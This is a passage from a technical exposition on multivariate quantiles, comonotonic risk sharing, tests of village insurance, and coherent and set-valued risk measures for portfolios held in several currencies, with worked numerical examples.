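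A decision maker who cares only about a prospect's value needs to estimate only ρ_μ(X). *Distributional Limit Theory for Optimal Transport* (2025) gives a central limit theorem for transport costs that holds in every dimension. The random error in the estimated cost is of order 1/√n, so a large number of attributes harms the estimate through bias. Small samples understate ρ_μ on average, making prospects look safer than they are, because ρ_μ(X) is the minimum of E[V(U)] + E[V\*(X)] over convex functions V, and an average of minima is never above the minimum of the average. For instance, two draws from Split are identical half the time and then look like a sure payment. With μ uniform on the square, the estimate from two draws averages 0.58, while the true value is 0.67.

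Confidence intervals for the map itself are harder to construct. The central limit theorem that Balakrishnan and colleagues describe covers smooth distributions in dimension d ≥ 3 on a torus, where opposite edges are joined so that there is no boundary. The theory is more complete for regularised maps with a fixed ε, but it gives intervals for the regularised map, not for the μ-quantile function.

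### Vector quantile regression

The distribution of a prospect often depends on observed characteristics. An exporter's receipts in dollars and euros, for example, may depend on the size of the firm. *Vector quantile regression*, which Carlier, Chernozhukov and Galichon introduced in 2016, estimates a separate μ-quantile map for each value z of a characteristic. It assumes that the map is linear in z:

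Q(u | z) = β₀(u) + β₁(u)z.

For every z, the right-hand side must be the gradient of a convex function of u. With one attribute this is ordinary quantile regression.

As Galichon and Henry's guide explains, β₀ and β₁ are the gradients of two functions B₀ and B₁ that minimise

E[B₀(U) + B₁(U)E[z]] + E[max_u (u·X − B₀(u) − B₁(u)z)].

The dual problem is to find the vector U with distribution μ that maximizes E[X·U], subject to the condition that the average of z is the same at every value of U. Without this condition, U could absorb the effect of z, and large firms might occupy one part of the reference region and small firms another.

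For an example, let μ be standard normal and let

Q(u | z) = (2u₁ + (1 − z)u₂, (1 − z)u₁ + u₂).

At z = 0 this is the normal prospect from the earlier examples, whose attributes have a correlation of 0.95. At z = 2 the variances are the same but the correlation is −0.95. Separate quantile regressions for dollars and euros would show no difference between these two firms.

In the example, the linear form fails for z above 2.41, because the matrix of the map then has a negative eigenvalue and the formula is no longer a μ-quantile function. A model that fits well for the firms in a sample can therefore fail for larger ones. With one attribute, the corresponding problem is that estimated quantile curves can cross. The linear form is still useful in practice because any weighted sum of the quantiles is also linear in z, so the coefficients show how a characteristic changes the value of the prospect.

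Without the linear form, we have to estimate a whole map for each z from observations with similar characteristics. *Distributional Limit Theory for Optimal Transport* lists the best possible rate for this problem as unknown.

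## Efficient sharing of risks in several goods

Galichon and Henry's economic argument for μ-comonotonicity is that efficient risk sharing leads to it. Suppose several agents jointly own a risky total, such as a village's harvest. An *allocation* divides the total among them in every state. It *dominates* another allocation of the same total if every agent's share is at least as high in the concave order, so that every risk-averse agent weakly prefers it. An allocation is *efficient* if no other allocation dominates it and gives at least one agent a strictly less risky share.

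### Sharing a single payment

Karl Borch showed in 1962 that if expected-utility maximisers with given concave utilities share a single payment optimally, their shares are comonotonic. But the improvement on a non-comonotonic allocation could depend on the utilities, which insurers rarely know. Landsberger and Meilijson (1994), in *Co-monotone allocations, Bickel-Lehmann dispersion and the Arrow-Pratt measure of risk aversion*, removed this dependence by proving that for every allocation of a payment with a finite mean, there is a comonotonic allocation that dominates it.

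In their example, a homeowner has 1 in cash, a stock that pays 2 or nothing with equal probability, and a house worth 10 that has a 10% chance of total loss. Fair insurance on the house costs 1.

| | Stock pays, house intact | Stock fails, house intact | Stock pays, house lost | Stock fails, house lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Total | 13 | 11 | 3 | 1 |
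| Owner, full insurance | 12 | 10 | 12 | 10 |
| Insurer, full insurance | 1 | 1 | −9 | −9 |
| Owner, improved contract | 12 | 10.2 | 10.2 | 10 |
| Insurer, improved contract | 1 | 0.8 | −7.2 | −9 |

Full insurance is not comonotonic, because the owner has 12 when the total is 3 but only 10 when it is 11. Under the improved contract, the owner gives up 1.8 when the total is 3 and receives 0.2 more when it is 11. A total of 11 is nine times as likely as a total of 3, so both parties' means stay the same, and both positions become less risky.

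The general proof starts by replacing each share with its expected value given the total, which removes any risk unrelated to the total. If a share still falls as the total rises, a transfer between states like the one in the example makes both agents' shares less risky. With two agents and k possible totals, at most k(k − 1)/2 such transfers produce a comonotonic allocation. No further reallocation can improve this allocation for all risk-averse agents, because the quantile functions of comonotonic shares add up to that of the total. One agent's worst outcomes can therefore improve only if another's get worse.

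Carlier and colleagues proved that if an allocation is not comonotonic, some other allocation strictly dominates it. For a single payment, efficiency and comonotonicity are therefore equivalent. But efficiency for the concave order is a weak requirement. Suppose a farmer and a risk-neutral insurer each bear half of the crop risk. The allocation is comonotonic, so it is efficient in this sense, although both could gain if the insurer took more of the risk for a premium.

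Comonotonic sharing also removes any incentive to secretly destroy part of the total, because no share falls when the total rises. Blier-Wong and Lauzier (2026) call this the no-sabotage property in *Comonotonic improvement under feasibility constraints*. They show that the dominance theorem still holds under constraints on the shares if every allocation with less risky shares than a feasible one is also feasible. A regulator's cap on a quantile of each insurer's losses fails this condition. For example, a loss of 100 with probability 1% has a 98% quantile of zero, but a sure loss of 1, which is less risky, has a 98% quantile of 1. Under such caps, the best allocation may not be comonotonic.

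### The sharing problem with several goods

Now let the total X be a bounded random vector, and let Y₁, …, Y_m be the shares of m agents, each a vector with one entry per good. Carlier and colleagues call an allocation *strictly comonotone* if there are strictly convex cost functions ψ₁, …, ψ_m such that, in every state, the shares minimise

ψ₁(y₁) + … + ψ_m(y_m) subject to y₁ + … + y_m = x,

where x is the total in that state. We can think of ψ_i as agent i's utility with the sign reversed, multiplied by a positive weight. A strictly comonotone allocation is efficient, because any allocation that strictly dominated it would have a lower expected total cost.

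The first-order conditions determine the form of the shares. Suppose the cost functions are smooth and no bounds on individual shares bind.

1. At the minimum, moving a little of any good from one agent to another cannot lower the total cost. All agents therefore have the same vector of marginal costs, q = ∇ψ_i(y_i).
2. Since ψ_i is strictly convex, only one share has marginal cost q. This share is y_i = ∇φ_i(q), where φ_i is the convex conjugate of ψ_i.
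3. Adding the shares gives x = ∇(φ₁ + … + φ_m)(q). Inverting this equation expresses q as the gradient of a convex function of x.

The vector −q is the agents' common marginal utility, so it gives the shadow prices of the goods. Each share is thus the gradient of a convex function, evaluated at the same q. If q has a density, the shares are μ-comonotonic, where μ is the distribution of q.

Each agent's share is a function of the total, formed by composing the gradients of two convex functions. With one good, both gradients are nondecreasing, so the share never falls when the total rises. With several goods, the composition need not be a gradient, and an agent's share of one good can depend on the totals of all the other goods.

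### The dominance theorem

The multivariate theorem needs a minimum amount of convexity. Fix smooth, strictly convex functions w₁, …, w_m. An allocation is *w-strictly comonotone* if it solves the sharing problem for costs at least as convex as these, meaning that each ψ_i − w_i is convex. It is *w-comonotone* if its joint distribution is a limit of the joint distributions of such allocations. Carlier and colleagues prove the following:

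- For every allocation, there is a w-comonotone one that dominates it, and the dominance is strict unless the original allocation is itself w-comonotone.
- Every w-strictly comonotone allocation is efficient, and every efficient allocation is w-comonotone for every choice of w.
- The w-comonotone allocations are exactly the limits of efficient ones, so the choice of w does not matter.

Without strict convexity, every allocation would count as comonotone, because every allocation minimises the total cost when all the cost functions are constant. The functions w_i prevent the costs from becoming constant when we take limits. With one good, the w_i are unnecessary, because every comonotonic allocation minimises the total cost for some strictly convex costs.

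Limits are necessary because some efficient allocations do not solve any strictly convex problem. Suppose X is uniform on a square, and agent 1 receives (½x₁ + x₂, ½x₂) while agent 2 receives (½x₁ − x₂, ½x₂). An equal split of good 2 minimises the sum of the squared shares, so any allocation that dominates this one must also split good 2 equally. Given x₂, the agents then share only x₁. Both shares rise with x₁, so the univariate theorem rules out an improvement and the allocation is efficient. To solve a strictly convex problem, it would also have to equalise the two agents' marginal costs for every x. This is possible only if both cost functions are linear in good 1, in which case they are not strictly convex and every division of good 1 has the same total cost.

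To prove dominance, Carlier and colleagues minimise the expected value of w₁(Y₁) + … + w_m(Y_m) over all allocations that dominate the original one. The solution therefore dominates the original, but it is harder to prove that the solution is w-comonotone, which they do by convex duality.

### What is lost with two goods and two agents

With one good, an extra dollar in the total raises each agent's share by between zero and one dollar. The set of efficient allocations is therefore compact, apart from sure transfers between agents. It is also convex, so the average of two efficient contracts is efficient. These properties make it easy to prove that optimal contracts exist. Carlier and colleagues show, using quadratic costs, that compactness and convexity both fail when there are two goods.

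Let ψ_i(y) = ½ y·S_i⁻¹y, where S_i is a symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues. The first-order conditions give y_i = S_i q and x = (S₁ + S₂)q, so agent 1 receives S₁(S₁ + S₂)⁻¹x. For the first counterexample, let

S₁ = [[1/2, 1/(8√n)], [1/(8√n), 1/(2n)]],

and let S₂ be the same matrix with negative off-diagonal entries. Then S₁ + S₂ is diagonal with entries 1 and 1/n, and agent 1's sharing matrix is

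[[1/2, √n/8], [1/(8√n), 1/2]].

Agent 1's share of good 1 responds to the total of good 2 with coefficient √n/8, which has no upper bound. For n = 64, the shares are

- agent 1: (½x₁ + x₂, x₁/64 + ½x₂)
- agent 2: (½x₁ − x₂, −x₁/64 + ½x₂).

Having more of good 2 makes good 1 more valuable to agent 1 and less valuable to agent 2. It is therefore efficient to move good 1 from agent 2 to agent 1 when good 2 is plentiful. As n grows, both agents become more averse to variation in good 2 relative to good 1, so the price of good 2 reacts more strongly to the total amount of good 2, and the transfers of good 1 become larger.

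This allocation does not have the no-sabotage property. Adding the same linear function to both utilities leaves the shares unchanged, so we can assume that both goods have the same positive price. For each unit of good 2 that agent 2 secretly destroys, agent 2 loses half a unit of good 2 but gains one unit of good 1.

The second counterexample averages two efficient sharing rules. For the first rule, S₁ has diagonal entries 1 and 1 and off-diagonal entries √(1 − ε). For the other, it has diagonal entries 1 and n and off-diagonal entries √(n − ε). In each case, S₂ again reverses the sign of the off-diagonal entries. With n = 16 and ε close to zero, agent 1's sharing matrices are approximately

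[[0.5, 0.5], [0.5, 0.5]] and [[0.5, 0.125], [2, 0.5]].

Their sum is [[1, 0.625], [2.5, 1]], which has determinant 1 − 0.625 × 2.5 ≈ −0.56, so their average also has a negative determinant. But every sharing matrix S₁(S₁ + S₂)⁻¹ has a positive determinant, because it is a product of two matrices with positive determinants. The average is therefore not a sharing matrix, and the set of these matrices is not convex.

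The averaged rule can leave both agents with more risk than necessary. Suppose the total deviates from its mean by a(1, 2) + b(1, −2), where a and b are independent with mean zero. The averaged rule gives agent 1 a deviation of 1.125a(1, 2) − 0.125b(1, −2), and agent 2 a deviation of −0.125a(1, 2) + 1.125b(1, −2). Both would bear less risk if agent 1 took a(1, 2) and agent 2 took b(1, −2).

### Tests on consumption data

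If people share risks efficiently, each household's consumption should depend on the group's total resources, not on the household's own luck. Townsend (1994), in *Risk and Insurance in Village India*, tested this prediction with annual data from 1975 to 1984 on about 40 households in each of three poor farming villages in southern India. He regressed household consumption on the village average and the household's own income. Under full insurance, the coefficient on own income is zero.

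Townsend rejected full insurance statistically, but the effects were small. In the pooled regressions, the coefficients on total income and crop profits had a median of 0.05 and a maximum of 0.14, so a household that earned 100 rupees less typically consumed about 5 rupees less. Sickness and unemployment had almost no effect. The landless were less well insured, especially in the village of Aurepalle, where their coefficient on total income was 0.36, compared with 0.04 for farmers. Carlier and colleagues cite the study as evidence against comonotonicity, but Townsend called full insurance "a surprisingly good benchmark".

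The US evidence is much less favourable. Attanasio and Davis (1996), in *Relative Wage Movements and the Distribution of Consumption*, found that shifts in men's wages across birth cohorts and education groups in the 1980s led to large changes in the distribution of household consumption. They called this a "spectacular failure" of insurance between groups. They stress that the wage shifts were systematic and publicly observable, so insurers' inability to verify losses is not an obvious explanation.

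Carlier and colleagues suggest that tests with a single good may reject efficiency because they leave out how people compensate each other across goods. This could happen with the n = 64 allocation. At equal fixed prices, agent 2's total consumption is about 0.48x₁ − 0.5x₂, which falls when good 2 is plentiful, while agent 1's rises. A test based on total spending would therefore reject efficiency. If agent 1 produces most of good 2, agent 1's income would also help predict agent 1's spending, even after controlling for the group's average spending.

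Townsend's results provide some support for this idea. His main measure of consumption is the total value of food, cooking oil and clothing, but he also controls for the village's average leisure or labour, in case leisure affects the value of consumption. These controls are significant in many of his regressions.

But having several goods can explain only some kinds of failure. Replacing each share with its expected value given the total reduces risk for vectors too, so an efficient share still depends only on the group's totals. If a household's income shock is unrelated to the total of any good, including leisure, the shock should not affect the household's consumption. It is unclear how much of the US result the totals of other goods could explain.

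### Testing efficiency with several goods

The dominance proof suggests a test statistic, the largest reduction in the expected value of w₁(Y₁) + … + w_m(Y_m) that we can get by replacing the observed allocation with one that dominates it. The statistic is zero if the allocation is w-comonotone and positive otherwise. Suppose one agent holds Split and the other holds Split′, so that the total is (1,1) in every state. With w_i(y) = ‖y‖², the expected sum is 2. Giving each agent Sure lowers it to 1, so the statistic equals 1. Computing the statistic from real data requires searching over all dominating allocations, and Carlier and colleagues had no efficient algorithm for this.

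Aloqeili, Carlier and Ekeland (2013), in *Restrictions and identification in a multidimensional risk-sharing problem*, propose a simpler test for expected-utility maximisers. The first step is to regress each household's consumption on the totals of all goods, which gives a matrix F_h for each household h. Under efficient sharing, F_h = S_h S, where S describes how prices respond to the totals and S_h describes how household h's consumption responds to prices. Both matrices are symmetric and S is the same for everyone, so a single invertible symmetric matrix σ = S⁻¹ must make F_hσ symmetric for every household.

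With two goods, σ has three distinct entries, and each household imposes one linear equation on them. The last household's equation follows from the others because the matrices F_h add up to the identity. Four households therefore leave three equations in three unknowns, which have a non-zero solution only if their determinant is zero. With three or more goods, three households are enough to impose a restriction. The following allocation fails the test.

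| Household | Consumption of good 1 | Consumption of good 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25x₁ + 0.10x₂ | 0.05x₁ + 0.25x₂ |
| 2 | 0.25x₁ + 0.05x₂ | 0.10x₁ + 0.25x₂ |
| 3 | 0.30x₁ | 0.20x₂ |
| 4 | 0.20x₁ − 0.15x₂ | −0.15x₁ + 0.30x₂ |

Household 1's consumption requires σ₁₁ = 2σ₂₂, and household 2's requires σ₂₂ = 2σ₁₁, so both are zero. Household 3's consumption then requires σ₁₂ = 0. No invertible σ meets all three conditions, so this allocation is inefficient whatever the households' utility functions.

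The test also works if we treat groups of households as single agents, so it could be applied to regional or international data. But the condition is necessary, not sufficient, so an inefficient allocation can pass. The test also assumes that agents commit to a sharing rule before they know the totals.

If the equations determine σ up to scale, the sharing rule also determines the shadow prices, up to a common factor and an added constant. Rescaling a reference distribution by a common factor or adding a constant to it does not affect μ-comonotonicity, so data on an efficient group could in principle identify its μ. Proportional sharing is an exception, because if every household receives a fixed fraction of all goods, any symmetric σ satisfies the equations and the data give no information about prices.

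Neither test seems to have been applied to real data. Aloqeili and his coauthors used none, and among the works that the economics index IDEAS lists as citing Carlier and colleagues, none has a title that mentions an empirical test of multivariate comonotonicity. The closest study, Fafchamps and Shrinivas's *Intertemporal Risk Pooling in Village Economies* (2024), tests risk pooling separately for each good with recent data from Indian villages. It uses inverse Engel curves to infer a household's total spending from its consumption of one good. This allows richer and poorer households to buy different mixes of goods, but it does not test whether one vector of shadow prices explains everyone's consumption of all goods together.

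## Risk measures for portfolios in several currencies

A *risk measure* turns a distribution of losses into a number, such as the capital that a regulator requires a bank to hold. In this section we write L = −X for the losses on a prospect X, so larger amounts are worse.

### Coherent risk measures and Kusuoka's theorem

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a risk measure R should have. For single losses L and M, they are:

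- *Monotonicity*: if L is at most M in every state, then R(L) ≤ R(M).
- *Cash invariance*: a sure extra loss of m raises the risk by m.
- *Positive homogeneity*: R(kL) = kR(L) for every k ≥ 0.
- *Subadditivity*: R(L + M) ≤ R(L) + R(M).

Banks often use *value-at-risk*, a quantile of the loss, but it is not subadditive. Suppose a bank has two independent loans that each lose 100 with probability 4%. The 95% quantile of each loss is zero. But the probability that at least one loan defaults is 7.84%, so the 95% quantile of the total loss is 100. The bank could avoid its capital requirement by putting each loan in a separate subsidiary.

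*Expected shortfall* at level α is the average loss in the worst fraction α of cases. At α = 5%, it is 80 for each loan, because the loan defaults in four fifths of those cases. For the total of the two independent loans it is 103.2, less than the 160 obtained by adding the separate figures, so splitting the bank no longer lowers the requirement.

Kusuoka proved in 2001 that a coherent risk measure is law invariant and additive for comonotonic losses if and only if

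R(L) = ∫₀¹ φ(t) Q_L(t) dt

for some non-negative, nondecreasing weight function φ. For expected shortfall, φ is 1/α for the worst fraction α of losses and zero for the rest. These measures are the certainty equivalents of risk-averse people under Yaari's dual theory, with the sign reversed. If we drop comonotonic additivity, one weight function is no longer enough. The general law-invariant coherent measure is the supremum of a family of mixtures of expected shortfalls, as *A Characterization of Law-Invariant and Coherent Risk Measures through Optimal Transport* (2025) recalls.

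### Strong coherence

To extend the theorem to vectors of losses, Ekeland and colleagues replace comonotonic additivity with an axiom that does not mention comonotonicity. They call a risk measure *strongly coherent* if it is convex and continuous and satisfies *structure neutrality*:

R(L) + R(M) = sup { R(L′ + M′) : L′ distributed as L, M′ distributed as M }.

The argument again concerns a bank that could split into subsidiaries. The regulator wants to prevent the bank from lowering its total requirement by splitting, whatever the dependence between the units' losses, so the left-hand side must be at least as large as the right-hand side. Requiring more than this from separate units would be needlessly strict and would favour conglomerates, so the two sides should be equal.

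Expected shortfall satisfies the axiom in the loan example. If the loans always default together, the total loss is 200 with probability 4%, and its expected shortfall is 160, the sum of the loans' separate expected shortfalls. Value-at-risk violates the axiom because it is zero for each loan separately but 100 for the total loss under some combinations.

The name "neutrality" is somewhat misleading, because the rule still rewards a merger that diversifies. The bank with two independent loans needs 103.2, while two subsidiaries with one loan each need 160 in total. The rule is neutral only for a regulator who ignores what is known about the dependence between the loans and assumes the worst case. Ekeland and colleagues acknowledge that the axiom may seem too conservative, but reply that it is no more conservative than the usual axioms together with comonotonic additivity.

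### The representation theorem

Ekeland and colleagues prove that for vectors of losses with finite second moments, the strongly coherent risk measures are exactly the maximal correlation functionals ρ_μ. Here μ can be any distribution with finite second moments. It does not need to have a density.

We already know that ρ_μ is convex and subadditive, and that it is additive for losses that share the same U. The supremum in the axiom therefore equals ρ_μ(L) + ρ_μ(M), which proves one direction.

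The other direction, slightly simplified, runs as follows.

1. Setting L and M to zero in the axiom gives R(0) = 0. Setting only M to zero then shows that no rearrangement of L is riskier than L. The same applies with the roles exchanged, so R is law invariant.
2. Let M = L. By convexity, R(L + L′) ≤ ½R(2L) + ½R(2L′) = R(2L) for every rearrangement L′ of L. The axiom therefore gives 2R(L) = R(2L), and together with convexity this implies positive homogeneity.
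3. A convex, continuous and positively homogeneous functional is a supremum of linear ones. So R(L) is the supremum of E[L·D] over a closed convex set C of random weight vectors D. By law invariance, C contains every rearrangement of its members.
4. Rearranging M against D has the same effect as rearranging D against M. The axiom therefore says that R(L) + R(M) is the supremum of E[L·D] + E[M·D′] over pairs D, D′ in C *with the same distribution*.
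5. For a dense set of losses L, a single D_L in C attains the supremum, and any sequence in C that approaches the supremum converges to D_L. Take two such losses, L and M. By step 4, pairs with equal distributions approach both suprema at once, so D_L and D_M have the same distribution. Call it μ.
6. Hence R = ρ_μ on a dense set, and by continuity everywhere.

Structure neutrality thus narrows the possible weight distributions to one. Without it, a law-invariant coherent measure is a supremum of ρ_μ over several references μ. This might suit a regulator who cannot decide between references, but units assessed separately may then need more capital in total than the same units combined, whatever the dependence between their risks.

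If μ has a density, a similar argument gives a direct extension of Kusuoka's theorem. Any lower semicontinuous risk measure that is convex, law invariant and additive for μ-comonotonic losses equals ρ_ν, where ν is a shifted and rescaled copy of μ. If ν is the distribution of a risk-averse decision maker's weights, then ρ_ν(−X) = −γ(X), so ranking payments from least to most risky gives the same order as the dual theory's ranking from best to worst.

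Strong coherence does not include monotonicity. As in the dual theory, we have to require non-negative weights, which here means a non-negative reference vector.

The theorem also depends on the class of losses. Ekeland and Schachermayer (2011), in *Law invariant risk measures on L∞(ℝd)*, show that for bounded losses a strongly coherent and monotone measure can have a second term:

R(L) = s × (average of the worst possible value of θ·L over price vectors θ) + (1 − s)ρ_μ(L),

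where s is between 0 and 1. With one currency, the extra term is s times the largest possible loss, the limit of expected shortfall as α goes to zero. No reference distribution can produce this term, because it would have to put all its weight on events of vanishing probability. The term disappears if we impose a stronger form of continuity.

Cash invariance has two versions for vectors. In the weaker version, adding one unit of every currency to the reserves lowers the risk by one. In the stronger version, adding one unit of any single currency lowers the risk by one, so sure amounts of different currencies count equally.

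### Multivariate expected shortfall

Ekeland and colleagues define the α-expected shortfall of a vector by choosing the reference vector U = (1/α, …, 1/α) with probability α and U = 0 otherwise. For two currencies,

E[L·U] = (1/α) × E[(L₁ + L₂) × 1_A],

where 1_A is 1 on an event A of probability α and 0 elsewhere. The maximum puts A where the total loss is highest, so the result is the ordinary expected shortfall of L₁ + L₂. (Their final formula omits the factor 1/α.)

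The measure adds dollars to euros one for one. Replacing the second coordinate of U by 1.1/α would value a euro at 1.10 dollars, but the rate would still be the same in every state. The multivariate theory was meant to avoid this aggregation at fixed prices, which arises here because the reference lies on a line.

Other reference distributions keep each currency's weights the same but vary how the weights are combined across currencies. Let α = 1/2, so that each coordinate of U is 2 in half of the states and 0 in the others. The table gives ρ_μ when the bank *loses* the amounts in Split, Joint or Sure.

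| States with high weights on dollars and on euros | Split | Joint | Sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same states | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Independent | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Opposite states | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The first row is the multivariate expected shortfall of Ekeland and colleagues. As with the weights in the dual theory, the dependence within the reference determines whether Split or Joint is the riskier loss. In both Split and Joint, each currency alone has an expected shortfall of 1, so a regulator who measured the currencies separately and added the results would require 2 for each loss.

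None of the three references has a density, but adding a little independent noise to U gives it a density and barely changes the values. A regulator who requires a density can therefore still treat currencies as *almost* perfect substitutes.

### A normally distributed portfolio under two references

Suppose a bank's dollar and euro losses are jointly normal with mean zero, standard deviations of 3 and 4 million, and correlation r. Let the reference be normal with mean zero, unit variances and correlation c. For two currencies, the general formula for normal distributions becomes

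ρ_μ(L) = √(25 + 24 × [cr + √((1 − c²)(1 − r²))]).

| Correlation of the losses | Reference with c = 0 | Reference with c = 0.8 | Standard deviation of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = −0.6 | 6.65 | 5.00 | 3.26 |
| r = 0.6 | 6.65 | 6.93 | 6.28 |

For the portfolio with r = −0.6, changing the reference from c = 0 to c = 0.8 lowers the measured risk by a quarter, because the negative correlation counts as a hedge only under the second reference. It counts most as c approaches 1, where ρ_μ approaches the standard deviation of the total.

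If the reference U has mean m, adding a certain loss b raises the maximal correlation risk measure ρ_μ by b·m. Both references above have mean zero, so the measured risk does not change if the bank becomes certain to lose another million. A regulator who wants the measure to reflect expected losses therefore needs a reference with positive means.

### Averages that keep the direction of the loss

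A single number does not say whether a bank is exposed to dollars, euros or both. Bercu, Bigot and Thurin (2024), in *Monge-Kantorovich superquantiles and expected shortfalls with applications to multivariate risk measurements*, therefore define a vector for each direction. They use the spherical uniform reference, under which the length of u measures how extreme the outcome Q_L(u) is. For a direction v of length 1 and a level α, their *centre-outward superquantile* is

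S(αv) = (1/(1 − α)) ∫_α^1 Q_L(tv) dt.

This is the average of the losses beyond level α along the image of one ray. It corresponds to what we have called expected shortfall. Bercu and colleagues instead use that name for the average from 0 to α, which describes central outcomes.

We average the outcomes beyond level α separately along each ray. If we averaged them all together and the distribution were symmetric about zero, losses in opposite directions would cancel and the average would be zero. For independent standard normal losses and α = 0.75, the superquantile is about (2.15, 0) in the dollar direction and (1.52, 1.52) in the direction where both losses are high.

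The superquantiles for all directions together determine the distribution of L, so they describe the risk without summarizing it. To summarize it, Bercu and colleagues select the point on the level-α quantile contour with the largest sum of absolute components, which they call the *Vector-at-Risk*. The *Conditional-Vector-at-Risk* is the corresponding point for superquantiles. This selection again adds the currencies at par, although the resulting vector still shows the separate amounts. The definition also requires all components to be non-negative losses. Otherwise, a large gain in both currencies can tie with a large loss, as in the normal example.

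They apply the method to wind speed, wind gusts and air pressure at Parçay-Meslay in France. At level 0.5, the gust component of the Vector-at-Risk is 18.45 metres per second, whereas the median gust is 11.80. They conclude that univariate measures underestimate risk because they neglect correlations. But the same kind of gap appears for two independent standard normal losses, whose level-0.5 vector is (0.83, 0.83) although both medians are zero. At least part of the gap arises because the Vector-at-Risk is defined as the worst point on a contour, whereas a median is not defined as a worst case. Choosing that point also involves adding metres per second to millibars, so a change of units could produce a different vector.

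### Sets of sufficient reserves

Under ρ_μ, a reserve a = (a₁, a₂) is sufficient if a·E[U] ≥ ρ_μ(L). In the second row of the table for Split, Joint and Sure, where the high weights are independent, this means a₁ + a₂ ≥ 1.5. A reserve of 1.5 dollars and no euros is therefore sufficient for the losses in Split. But if the bank cannot exchange dollars for euros when the loss occurs, it cannot use this reserve to pay the creditors to whom it owes a euro.

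Jouini, Meddeb and Touzi (2004), in *Vector-valued coherent risk measures*, define the risk of a position as the set of all deterministic portfolios that make it acceptable. The reserves can be restricted to some of the currencies. Subadditivity means that if portfolio a makes position L acceptable and portfolio b makes position M acceptable, then a + b makes L + M acceptable. Hamel and Heyde later developed a duality theory for such measures.

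The simplest version permits no exchange between currencies. Hamel, Rudloff and Yankova (2012), in *Set-valued average value at risk and its computation*, show that if all currencies are eligible as reserves, the set consists of all a for which each aᵢ is at least the expected shortfall of Lᵢ. If only dollars are eligible and the expected shortfall of the euro losses is positive, the set is empty, because dollars cannot cover euro losses without exchange. This version depends only on the separate distribution of each currency's losses, so it gives the same set for Split and Joint.

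When the bank can exchange currencies, the dependence between its losses in them matters again. Cascos and Molchanov (2013), in *Multivariate Risk Measures*, call a position acceptable if some permitted exchange, made once the losses are known, leaves an acceptable risk in every currency. For example, suppose the bank loses the amounts in Split, Joint or Sure, and the regulator uses expected shortfall at level 1/2. Because the two outcomes are equally likely, the reserves must then cover the loss in both. Suppose also that the bank can buy one unit of either currency for 1.25 units of the other.

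- *Split.* If the bank loses a dollar, it needs a₂ ≥ 1.25(1 − a₁) to make up any shortage of dollars. If it loses a euro, it needs a₁ ≥ 1.25(1 − a₂). The smallest equal reserves are 1.25/2.25 ≈ 0.56 of each currency. A bank that holds only dollars needs 1.25.
- *Joint.* The bank loses both currencies at once, so exchange cannot help a bank with equal reserves, and it needs 1 of each. A bank that holds only dollars needs 2.25.

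The table gives the smallest equal reserve in each currency for three exchange rules.

| Price of one unit of the other currency | Split | Joint | Sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exchange | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1.25 | 0.56 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |

Without exchange, losing Split is as bad as losing Joint, but with free exchange it is only as bad as losing Sure. At a price of 1.25 it is between the two, closer to Sure. The attitude to dependence here comes from the terms of exchange, which the bank can look up, whereas under ρ_μ it comes from the reference distribution.

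Cascos and Molchanov also give a continuous example. A firm has independent, normally distributed gains in two currencies, each with mean 0.5 and variance 1. One unit of the first currency initially costs 1.5 units of the second, and the later exchange rate is random, with mean 1.5. The regulator uses expected shortfall at level 5%. The table gives the required reserves at the initial exchange rate, in units of the first currency.

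| What the firm does with its final gains and losses | Reserve |
|---|---|
| No exchange | 2.60 |
| Converts everything to the first currency | 1.80 |
| Converts everything to the second currency | 1.78 |
| Divides the total between both currencies | 1.66 |
| The same, but can obtain at most one unit of either currency | 1.74 |

Dividing the total lowers the reserve by 36% compared with no exchange, and most of this reduction remains when exchange is limited. The reserve figures are upper bounds, because a better strategy might need less. The method also specifies which exchange the firm should make, which neither ρ_μ nor the superquantiles do.

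Law invariance is harder to defend when the exchange rate is random, because two dollar losses with the same distribution can require different reserves if one tends to occur when dollars are expensive. Cascos and Molchanov restore law invariance by applying it to the random set of all portfolios that the firm can reach by exchange, instead of to the vector of gains.

### Choosing between a number, a vector and a set

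Comparing the sets of reserves that cover two positions does not always rank the positions. Munari (2020), in *Multi-utility representations of incomplete preferences induced by set-valued risk measures*, ranks one position above another if every reserve that covers the second also covers the first. Suppose one position is empty and the other holds one dollar and owes one euro. Without exchange, a reserve of zero covers the empty position but not the dollar-euro position. A reserve of one euro and minus one dollar covers the dollar-euro position but not the empty one. Neither set of reserves contains the other, so the positions are not comparable. They remain so if a unit of either currency costs 1.25 units of the other, but become equally good if the currencies trade one for one at no charge.

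A regulator can rank every pair of portfolios by fixing prices for the currencies and comparing the cheapest sufficient reserves. Munari shows that the rankings for all non-negative price vectors together contain the same information as the ranking by sets. For the version without exchange, Hamel and colleagues find that the cheapest reserve at prices w costs w₁ times the expected shortfall in dollars plus w₂ times the expected shortfall in euros, so diversification between the two currencies does not lower the cost.

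A regulator who compares many banks, or sets a single limit for all of them, needs one number and can use ρ_μ after choosing a reference. A risk manager who wants to know what a severe loss in dollars, or in both currencies, typically looks like can use the superquantiles. Someone deciding how much of each currency to deposit needs the set.

The set is most useful when exchange is possible but costly or limited. Cascos and Molchanov show that if the bank can exchange currencies freely at known, fixed rates, the set is a half-space, so one number describes it completely. If no exchange is possible, a separate expected shortfall for each currency is enough. Between these extremes, the cheapest reserve depends on today's prices and the later cost of exchange. In the Split example, reserves of 0.56 in each currency are cheapest as long as a euro costs between 0.80 and 1.25 dollars today, and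 a bank that held only dollars would pay more than necessary.

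## Measuring inequality in several attributes at once

An allocation of income, education and health among people has the same mathematical form as a risky prospect. The random vector X gives each person's bundle instead of the bundle paid in each state, and probabilities become shares of the population. Galichon and Henry use this correspondence, which earlier authors had noted for single attributes, to apply the multivariate dual theory to inequality.

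| Choice under risk | Measurement of inequality |
|---|---|
| State of the world | Person |
| Prospect | Allocation of attributes |
| Value of a prospect, γ(X) | Social evaluation of an allocation |
| Law invariance | Anonymity |
| Comonotonic payments | Sources of income that rank people in the same way |

*Anonymity* means that only the number of people with each bundle matters, not who they are. The concave order also applies to inequality. In a finite population, X is above Y in this order if each person's bundle in X is a weighted average of the bundles in Y, where the weights form a table in which each row and each column adds up to one. With one attribute, this is the Pigou–Dalton principle that a transfer from a richer person to a poorer one lowers inequality if it is smaller than the gap between them.

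### Generalised Gini functions

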